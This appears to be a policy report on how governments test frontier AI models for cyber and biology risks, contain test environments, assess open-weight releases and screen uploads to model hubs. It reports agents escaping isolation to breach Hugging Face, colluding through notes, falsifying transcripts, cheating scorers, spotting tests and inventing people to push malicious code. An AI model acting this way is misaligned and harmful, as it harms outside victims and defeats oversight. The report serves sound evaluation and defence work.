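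Testers can score a run by whether the model finished or by how many steps it completed, and the two scores can rank models differently. Suppose model A stops at step 22 of a 32-step attack in all ten runs. Model B finishes three runs and stops at step 5 in the other seven, for an average of 13.1 steps. Model A has the better average, but only model B completes the attack, and an attacker can keep trying until it works, so an agency should report both figures.

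In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The new Mythos version was also the first model to finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. An agency that had tested only the earlier version would have underestimated the newer one, although both have the same name. Two Astra models later succeeded in every completed run on the harder Zero Energy network. A range can't be used to compare models once they all succeed every time, so an agency has to keep building harder ranges.

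A failed run can also be hard to interpret. The Decoder reports that when GPT-5.5 failed on Cooling Tower, it got stuck in the office network and never reached the industrial controls. The result is therefore almost no evidence of whether the model could sabotage machinery. Testers could find out by starting some runs at a later stage of the attack.

Like Zero Energy, these ranges have no active defenders. According to AISI, they also lack defensive software, and an agent loses no points for setting off alarms, so a clumsy attack that a real security team would stop within minutes can get full marks. Adding defenders would make the test more realistic, but human defenders' performance varies from day to day, which would make models harder to compare.

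Scored challenges can also miss a model's most serious abilities. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges based on real systems. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category (Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). Yet OpenAI's own investigation found that Astra could break out of a web browser's protections and take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. The company concluded that Astra met OpenAI's threshold for critical cyber capability (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). These results don't contradict each other, because the tests had different targets and probably different budgets. But an agency that looked only at the hardest category could have underestimated Astra. This is a reason to leave some of the 30 days for experts to explore freely.

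### A biology test

Testers can't ask anyone to make a biological weapon, so every biology test uses a substitute task. The quickest is a set of several hundred questions about laboratory work, which a program can score in hours. In a more demanding test, the model plans a harmless experiment or works out why one failed, and biologists mark its answers against a list of points agreed in advance. Testers can also have AI agents work on research software. In October 2026, AISI reported on whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information.

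Measuring how much a model helps real people requires a controlled trial. Suppose 60 people without laboratory training try a harmless procedure that uses some of the same skills as dangerous work. Half can use the model and the internet, and the other half can use only the internet. If 12 people succeed with the model and 6 succeed without it, the success rate for that procedure is twice as high with the model.

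Even with this invented result, the test would be far from a real attack. A terrorist would also have to get materials and equipment, keep the work secret and probably complete many more steps, and failing at any of these could stop the project. The trial could also underestimate the danger, because a trained biologist might get more from the model than a beginner, and volunteers may give up sooner than someone determined to cause harm.

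This kind of trial would be hard to fit into 30 days because the agency has to recruit people and book a safe laboratory. The agency could instead run a trial once or twice a year, and use the questions and planning tasks to check whether each new model is clearly better than the last model tested in a trial. A large improvement would justify a closer examination by specialists.

### What software can score

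NIST's main guidance on automated testing is an initial public draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. Its voluntary practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends automated benchmarks especially for organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but says they can't meet every objective.

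A team with 30 days is short of all three, so automation is attractive. Software can ask thousands of questions, start agent runs, compare flags, and try a fixed list of forbidden requests and count the refusals. It can also stop repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough, and AISI has published a free tool for deciding when to stop.

Specialists are still needed to build a new range, find new ways past safeguards, and judge a plan for an experiment. Published guidance is thinnest on these tasks. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government testing bodies, published a best-practice guide that doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. The guide also excludes safeguard testing and the special problems of testing agents, for which it refers readers to NIST's draft and other documents.

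Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives NIST its researchers' findings on how reliably AI agents perform. An agent that succeeds once in ten attempts would be of little use to an office worker but might be good enough for an attacker. A benchmark designed for buyers can therefore understate danger if it reports only typical performance.

### How a score can mislead

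Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. A model can also look more capable than it is if the test questions were in its training data, because it may recall the answers. Testers can detect this by writing new questions of equal difficulty. A model that scores 90% on the old set and 70% on the new one has probably seen some of the old questions. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. It will begin with models that handle images as well as text, so it doesn't yet solve the problem of leaked questions in weapons or hacking tests.

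Cheating is harder to correct for. AISI tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on tasks with explicit rules and an intended route to the flag. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five tried shortcuts or forbidden actions, and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. A model that finds a flag by looking up the answer has not shown that it can break into the system. But an agent that breaks into the scoring computer has demonstrated a different hacking skill, and testers should report that separately instead of just deleting the run.

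To find cheating, someone has to read the transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI tests behind the Hugging Face breach (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that the agents under test had successfully falsified.

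The agents' effort was apparently unnecessary. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, but Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not built that check, so an agent could have passed by working out a flag without breaking into anything. A compulsory programme would therefore need to check the method as well as the answer, and it should keep its logs on a separate system that the agent can't reach.

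Testers also have trouble hiding signs that a model is being tested, and these signs can change how it behaves. AISI placed an open-source agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide clues about where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. Testers can measure the effect by running the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible. If the model behaves worse in the second version, its good behaviour in the first is weak evidence about how it will act after release.

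Developers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests and graders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses such remarks and cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability. A model may also recognise a test without remarking on it. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, though most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them.

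That overview also found that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But in AISI's simulations, reported the same month, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI averaged over many situations and AISI tested one. An agency that relied on OpenAI's overall result would have missed the increase in supply chain attacks.

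Along with the scores, the final report should state the model version, the testers' level of access, the computing budget, the number of runs and any cheating. It should also list the tests that the agency could not run. The developer needs enough detail to fix the faults, while a public summary can leave out anything that would help an attacker or reveal the test questions.

### Tests that reached real systems

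Several tests in 2026 harmed or threatened people who were not involved in them. In the most serious case, in July, OpenAI was measuring whether its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off the cyber filters and blocked direct internet access, but the agents shared an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI, agents used previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, with the help of login details they found online, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

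OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Agents had been leaving each other notes on the shared service since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the cyber test but advised that it could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had gained administrator control of the service, so they took it offline and repaired it. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI did not connect its tests to the breach until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

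Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because the supposed flaw could not be exploited, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The investigators took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at the days around the attack. The account of the earlier warnings therefore relies mostly on what OpenAI said.

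AISI had a similar failure later that month. This failure is the closest precedent for a compulsory programme because AISI is a government tester. AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, with the filters off and internet access deliberately allowed. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm (AISI's *Incident Report* (2026)).

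Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of about one in five for that model. The rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the filters were off and AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some agents had also received faulty instructions that made the task look impossible. But agents in other runs went outside the task even though they had everything they needed to solve it properly, so the faulty instructions are only part of the explanation.

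According to OpenAI, Irregular meant to keep its tests off the internet, but a configuration mistake left a connection open. Irregular acknowledged in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that some models then took offensive actions against real systems. The three organisations each made a different mistake with the network. OpenAI trusted a shared service, AISI left internet access on, and Irregular mistakenly thought its access was off.

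### Containment for a compulsory programme

A law that required testing would multiply the number of risky runs. AISI's seven models produced 10 runs with unauthorised actions. At the same rate, an agency that tested 60 models a year in the same way would have about 86 such runs. The estimate is crude because almost all of AISI's 10 runs came from one model, but it shows that a compulsory programme couldn't rely on strangers to notice and refuse malicious code.

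The test network should start with no outside connection, direct or indirect. Testers can copy the tools an agent needs into the environment in advance, and give each run its own software service and login details so that agents can't find one another. Isolation makes the test less realistic, because a human attacker can search the internet for help. Testers can recover some realism by simulating the outside world, as AISI did when it studied Astra's supply-chain attacks. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default.

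Before the model arrives, a separate team should try to break out of the test environment with the help of AI agents. AISI has built a benchmark that measures whether agents can escape such environments, and in early July it published an exercise in which frontier models searched its own research platform for configuration mistakes. That kind of search might have caught Irregular's open connection. It would not have prevented AISI's own incident three weeks later, because staff in that case had opened the connection on purpose. Someone therefore also has to review the design of each test.

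Testers need to monitor runs as they happen. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of the first alert, but by then the agents had been acting for up to three days. General security software had noticed unusual traffic, but nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. An agent can do a lot in an hour, so in a government test, software should suspend a run as soon as the agent attempts an outside connection, and a person can then decide whether to restart it.

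Someone should also confirm that each task has a solution and tell the agent which systems and people are off limits. These precautions take little effort and remove one of the pressures OpenAI and AISI both identified. The barriers are still needed, because agents in both incidents did things their tasks did not require.

The statute would have to settle who can stop a test, who must warn the victims, and who pays for any damage. If the law requires a developer to hand over its model with the safeguards off, the developer can fairly claim that the agency should pay if the agency's network fails. The same containment standard should apply to developers' own tests, because a law that secured only the government's laboratories would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

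## Testing a model whose weights will be published

Testers can examine a hosted model in roughly the form its users will get. Once a developer publishes the weights, users can change the model, so testers have to estimate what the most dangerous plausible version could do. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make removing them slow or expensive.

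Refusals are therefore weak evidence of safety in this kind of test. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticise developers of earlier open-weight models for estimating harm from refusal rates, because those rates describe only the version the developer released.

### Setting the attacker's budget

The evaluator first decides what kind of attacker to imitate and how much money, skill, data and time that attacker has. The evaluator then modifies the model as that attacker could, runs capability evaluations on the result, and compares the scores with those of models that anyone can already download.

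The test result depends heavily on the budget the evaluator assumes an attacker has. An attacker with $100 could probably remove a model's refusals but might not be able to teach it much. One with $1 million and a team of specialists might add new abilities. If the evaluator sets the budget too low, they could pass a model that a well-funded criminal group could make dangerous. If they assume the resources of a large state, almost every capable model could fail, even though such a state could train its own.

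### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used this approach before the company released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, on 5 August 2025. The table shows their choices.

| Step | OpenAI's choice |
|---|---|
| Define the attacker | A skilled team with good training software, specialist data and at least $1 million for computing, but unable to build a similar model from scratch |
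| Modify the model | Remove its refusals, then train one version further in biology and another in hacking |
| Test capability | Biology questions and laboratory troubleshooting; hacking competitions and five simulated networks |
| Compare | Three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3 |

The attacker OpenAI describes differs from a real developer more in expertise than in money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the training run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum.

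After the extra training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. On OpenAI's four main biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On four further tests by SecureBio, the modified model scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528.

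Training in hacking made little difference. The modified model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level competition challenges, and no model completed any of the five simulated networks unaided. The training had no refusals to remove, because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of software, but would probably be noticed on a live system.

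OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach its High threshold and added little to what other open models could do. The evidence for the second conclusion is stronger, because OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models and so probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over them. But it may have understated gpt-oss's absolute capabilities, because it used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not try adding back the biology documents it had filtered out before training.

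### What outsiders could check

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release. They read a draft, received unpublished details of the training data and met OpenAI's researchers for an hour. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked most urgent.

METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) describes METR's narrow role. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was wise. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the review before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR made one material edit, removing a reference to a confidential draft, but did not change its conclusions.

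One of METR's concerns was ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. The older o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests but not on this one, so a small error in it could have changed the overall judgement. OpenAI corrected a version that had overestimated performance and reran the models. METR also asked what scores would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or its reasons, so the reviewers could not check them.

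People began removing gpt-oss's refusals after its release, as OpenAI had expected. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* counts hundreds of versions without safeguards, and Casper and colleagues put downloads of the original at more than 3 million a month. These versions don't show that anyone has trained gpt-oss for weapons work, though a group that had done so would have little reason to publish the result.

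Such tests would be expensive for a government to run itself. At $1 million each, the bottom of OpenAI's range, ten would use up CAISI's regular budget for a year. CAISI would also need training software as good as the developer's. It would be cheaper for the developer to modify the model while government evaluators set the attacker's budget, inspect the training and rerun the most important tests. Small laboratories would need help with the cost, or a rule that required expensive modification only if a cheaply modified model came close to the threshold.

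### What later developers have done

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides OpenAI's whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

Meta used a less demanding argument for Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that it published in August 2026. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card, describes chemistry and biology tests in which Glimmer scored about as well as other models of its size and below larger open ones. On virology troubleshooting, for example, it scored 37.0% and Kimi K3 scored 48.0%. Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats. It inferred a "moderate or lower" cyber risk from the fact that Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, a closed model with that rating, rather than from a separate test.

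The card doesn't describe any test of a version retrained to cause harm. Meta's inference is reasonable for Glimmer as published, but less so for a version that someone has trained further on hacking, since that version might no longer be weaker than Muse Spark.

The same argument would be harder to make for Muse Spark. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, the model probably reached the company's "high risk" category for chemistry and biology before Meta added safeguards, and Meta released it as a hosted model with those safeguards. Meta plans to publish the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, and people who download them could remove the refusals that helped justify the hosted release. If Muse Spark 1.2 knows as much about chemistry and biology as the earlier model, Meta would need evidence that the modified model was still safe enough, or that other open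 models already offered the same help.

### Marginal risk and the problem of small steps

OpenAI and Meta both relied on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists, which NTIA also used as its standard in 2024. If three equally capable models are already available to download, withholding a fourth protects almost nobody and deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool. This is a good argument when the models really are equivalent, and it spares a regulator from deciding how much total danger is acceptable.

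But the comparison can change within weeks. SecureBio found that the modified gpt-oss was generally ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528, the best open model when its work began. Then other companies released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI found that both were competitive with the modified gpt-oss in biology. These releases reduced the marginal risk of publishing gpt-oss.

Each release in a series can also pass this test while the total risk grows. Suppose a regulator considers a score of 60 on a weapons test dangerous and allows any release that beats the best open model by less than 5 points. The best open model scores 40. Five developers then publish models, each scoring 4 points higher than the last. Every release passes, and the fifth scores 60. Wallace and colleagues warn about this problem and recommend that developers consider absolute risk as well.

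Under a pure marginal test, the least careful developers can set the standard for everyone else. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. The second company could then cite that release to justify its own. A regulator could prevent this by setting an absolute limit, or by comparing every new model with what was public on a fixed date. Either rule would sometimes block a model that adds nothing to what is already available. That might be acceptable if the existing models are hard to use or not widely known, but it would be hard to justify if millions of people already have them.

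Comparing only success rates can also miss the risk added by a lower price. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on short hacking tasks. On the tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek for the same money.

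### Tests of models already published

Governments have mostly tested open-weight models in the form their developers released. These tests help track the gap between open and closed models, but they give only a lower bound on what a modified version could do.

CAISI has evaluated a series of Chinese models. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It chose the benchmarks before it saw the results, and two used questions that were not public.

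CAISI combined the scores using a method from school examinations. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, and the model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI then converts the abilities to a points scale on which 200 more points roughly triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would be expected to succeed about 93% of the time.

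CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. The gap had appeared to be about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. DeepSeek V4 Pro was close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics but far behind it in hacking, where DeepSeek's model solved an estimated 32% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. A regulator that accepted a developer's own comparison could therefore reach a very different conclusion about what the model adds.

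CAISI's latest published test of a Kimi model is a joint evaluation with AISI. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published preliminary results on 23 July and updated them on 12 August. They had little time, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of tests.

One of these was ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model in June. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable models achieved it in an average of 20 tasks.

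On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. If each further attempt had a 10% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 would have an 88% chance of at least one complete break-in on a similar undefended network. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop any of this work, so the testers did not have to remove them.

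Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service before the planned release of its weights, which gave two governments time to publish test results. Casper and colleagues recommend such staged releases because developers can watch for unexpected uses and improve their safeguards while they still control access. A law could require developers to host a model for, say, 30 days before publishing its weights, which would give testers more time than the week they had with Kimi K3. The requirement would also burden small laboratories that can't afford to host a large model.

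### What a lag of four to seven months offers

AISI's own estimate of the gap, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (July 2026), matches each open model with the closed model that performed most like it, then counts the months between their releases. AISI used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a smaller set of simulated networks. The table shows AISI's results beside CAISI's.

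| Open model | Tester | Type of test | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |

AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months is based on GLM-5.2, the more capable of the two models. CAISI's longer estimate doesn't contradict it, because CAISI tested a different mix of skills. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it tested the models on fewer networks than short tasks. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

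The delay between closed models and similar open ones gives a regulator advance notice. If a closed model shows a dangerous hacking ability on 1 January, a similar open model might follow as early as May. If officials took 30 days to confirm the finding and software companies took 60 more to fix the most exposed systems, they would finish around the start of April, a month before the open model could arrive. Testing the closed model before its launch would give them more time. Officials could also use the delay to prepare a test of modified versions of the next open models.

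The notice is less useful for biological threats. A software company can send out a fix within days, but a new vaccine or a better system for screening orders of genetic material usually takes much longer. AISI also measured only cyber ability and cautions against applying its estimate to other fields.

Officials also cannot count on having four months every time. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and its July estimate does not predict how quickly open models will match them. Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said in June that open models might be five to seven months behind and could soon have similar cyber abilities (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones three months after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared,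 though far less reliably than the best closed models. A regulator worried about a single successful attack should therefore plan for a shorter delay than one worried about reliable, large-scale use.

### Making weights harder to misuse

Developers would have a better case for publishing capable models if the weights resisted harmful changes. Most attempts add a defence after the main training, and attackers have usually been able to remove it. According to Casper and colleagues, designers often report that their defences withstand thousands of training examples, but even the best fail after several hundred steps of fine-tuning when other researchers attack them. A law should therefore require an outside team to try to defeat the defence before a developer's claim of tamper resistance counts.

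A more promising approach is to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Some learned from the full set of documents, and others learned from a set that software had filtered to remove documents about biology that could help with weapons. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents, including many harmless ones. Running a more selective version took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

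The filtered models did much worse on a test of weapons-related biology knowledge and no worse on unrelated tests. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the filtering held up through as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the defences added after training could withstand.

That is a large improvement on earlier methods but a small obstacle for a well-funded attacker. The original training used 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack. Casper and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning attacks of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, although collecting the right text could be harder. An attacker with the budget OpenAI assumes, at least $1 million, could run a much larger attack than O'Brien and colleagues did.

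Filtering also failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, because the models could then use it to answer questions they would otherwise have got wrong. Adding a defence that disrupts how a model processes harmful material helped, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with documents supplied in the prompt.

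Results from a much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, were less encouraging. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the model's training data and roughly halved its use of several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. With refusals removed from both models, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on biology tests, so reducing the data seems to have had little effect.

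In their 2026 review of this research, Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of the filter matter, but developers seldom publish enough about their filters for a proper comparison. Removing a whole scientific field seems to work better than removing a narrow topic. It is unclear whether filtering could work for hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

An evaluator can test a filtered model by giving it a search tool and relevant documents, both before and after fine-tuning. The evaluator's report should state both the final score and how much money and skilled work it took to reach the dangerous level. A model that becomes dangerous after $50 of fine-tuning might get the same score as one that needs $500,000, but far more people could misuse the first.

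## Building automated checks into a model hub

Users can upload models to Hugging Face without prior approval. Software then scans the files, usually within minutes, and the site shows a warning if a scan finds something suspicious. A government could add a compulsory pre-upload test to this system, but the existing scans find malicious code, not dangerous capabilities.

### What happens to an upload today

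A model's files sit in a repository, an online folder that records every change. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, each change triggers a scan with ClamAV, a free antivirus program. A scan can take a few minutes, and the file has no badge until it finishes. If the scan finds an infected file, Hugging Face warns visitors and advises the owner to remove it. Cisco, which makes network equipment and security software, supplies this scanning for every public file and has adapted ClamAV to AI models.

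Another check covers pickle, a widely used file format that can carry program code alongside the weights. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the site lists the outside functions that each pickle file calls. A user who sees a function for opening internet connections on that list has good reason to avoid the file. Hugging Face has also developed a safer format, safetensors, which stores weights without any code.

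Two outside companies, JFrog and Protect AI, also scan the files, but they treat code differently. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* says that code inside model files is not always malicious, so JFrog's scanner tries to reduce false alarms by analysing what the code would do. Protect AI flags any executable code as a risk, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. The same file could therefore get a clean result from one company and a warning from the other.

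Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. If each model has its own repository, about 3.7% of models had at least one issue. Protect AI sells scanning software, and its count includes code that may be harmless, so the number of real attacks could be much smaller. Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* describes a public database that rates every public model on Hugging Face as safe, suspicious or unsafe, and lets users dispute a rating.

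A warning protects only the people who see it, and a company whose software fetches models automatically might never see it. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes the warning as a little tag next to the file, and says that people who download models have little or no protection against malicious ones. Protect AI can block threats automatically for its own customers.

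Hugging Face can also act against a model because of its purpose. In comments to NTIA in 2024, it compared models designed for harm, such as harassment, to malware, and listed warnings, removal and gating (requiring users to get permission before downloading) as possible responses. These responses usually come after publication, and Hugging Face uses them sparingly. Thousands of models modified to stop refusing requests remain on the site.

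### Other ways to publish weights

If a rule applied only to Hugging Face, a developer whose model failed the checks there could upload the same files to ModelScope, a large Chinese hub run by Alibaba, which also develops the Qwen models. Checks at Hugging Face would still reach most of Qwen's users. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports that people have downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times across all platforms. About 2 billion of those downloads came from Hugging Face in 2026 alone.

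A Chinese hub should be able to find out who uploaded a model, because China's Cybersecurity Law requires online services that let people publish information to collect their users' real identities. China's compulsory safety assessment, however, would probably not apply to a hub that only distributes weights.

By contrast, a cloud company that offers a catalogue of models has its own staff choose which ones to list. They can check a few hundred models before listing them, which would be impossible for 3 million.

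People can also share weights directly between their computers, as xAI did when it released Grok in 2024. Hugging Face told NTIA that removing a model from a platform still drastically reduces its availability, which is probably true at least for casual users.

### A pipeline before publication

A hub could keep new files private, run a series of checks, and make the files downloadable only if they pass. Hugging Face already lets users keep repositories private, so the checks could begin when an owner asks to make one public.

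Some parts of this pipeline exist, and others come from separate proposals. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced a paper in which Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies on the risks of open-weight models. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) suggests that buyers could require a model bill of materials (a list of what went into a model) and combine it with technical checks. Dries Buytaert, founder of the web publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that distributors should be responsible for the origin and integrity of files, and developers for testing.

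| Step | On Hugging Face today | Who has proposed more |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the uploader and signature | Available but mostly optional | Microsoft and Nvidia, for companies that use models; Buytaert, for distributors |
| Scan the files | Yes, after upload | Holding files until the scan ends would be a small change |
| Identify the parent model | Mostly the uploader's own description | Cisco, for buyers |
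| Sort by risk | No | NTIA wanted government criteria for which models to test |
| Run behavioural tests | Not required | Dario Amodei, for capable models, open or closed |
| Hold doubtful cases for people | Moderation, usually after publication | NTIA listed keeping restricted weights off hubs as a possible later measure |
| Publish the result | File warnings, plus any results the developer adds | Artificial Analysis publishes a separate safety index |
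| Retest when files change | File scans only | The American AI Security Act would repeat the government's review of a developer's model |

### Who uploaded it, and what is it made from?

To sign a model, the publisher computes a digital fingerprint of the files and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the files haven't changed. Hugging Face already supports two-factor login, signed changes, and a "trusted publishers" feature for uploads from automated systems.

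Microsoft and Nvidia want companies to check a model's signature before they test its behaviour, and to record a missing signature as an open risk, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A hub could likewise publish a student's small unsigned model with a label, but require a signature for a large model whose uploader says it comes from a well-known laboratory. A signature shows only that someone with the right key approved the files. That person may be a dishonest publisher or a thief who stole the key.

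The hub has to scan a model's files before any test that runs the model, so that malicious code doesn't run on the hub's own machines. It could then convert the weights to safetensors and run the model on an isolated machine. Hugging Face has particular reason to take these precautions after the July 2026 breach.

Next, the hub would try to identify the upload's parent, the model it was derived from. Many uploads come from a few large families. Constellation Research, quoting a Hugging Face report, says that users added 180 to 210 repositories derived from Qwen each day in the first seven months of 2026. The third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed models and versions prepared for fine-tuning. If the hub has already tested the parent, it can often reuse the results for a compressed copy.

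Uploaders can name the wrong parent model or none at all. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compares the weights themselves, which is possible because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. Cisco used this method to study Nvidia's Nemotron models because Nvidia discloses which ones it built from Qwen weights and which from its own or Meta's. A publisher's nationality is weak evidence of a model's origin, since an American company's model can contain Chinese weights. Someone could hide a parent model by rearranging the weights without changing what the model does, so finding a match is stronger evidence than finding none.

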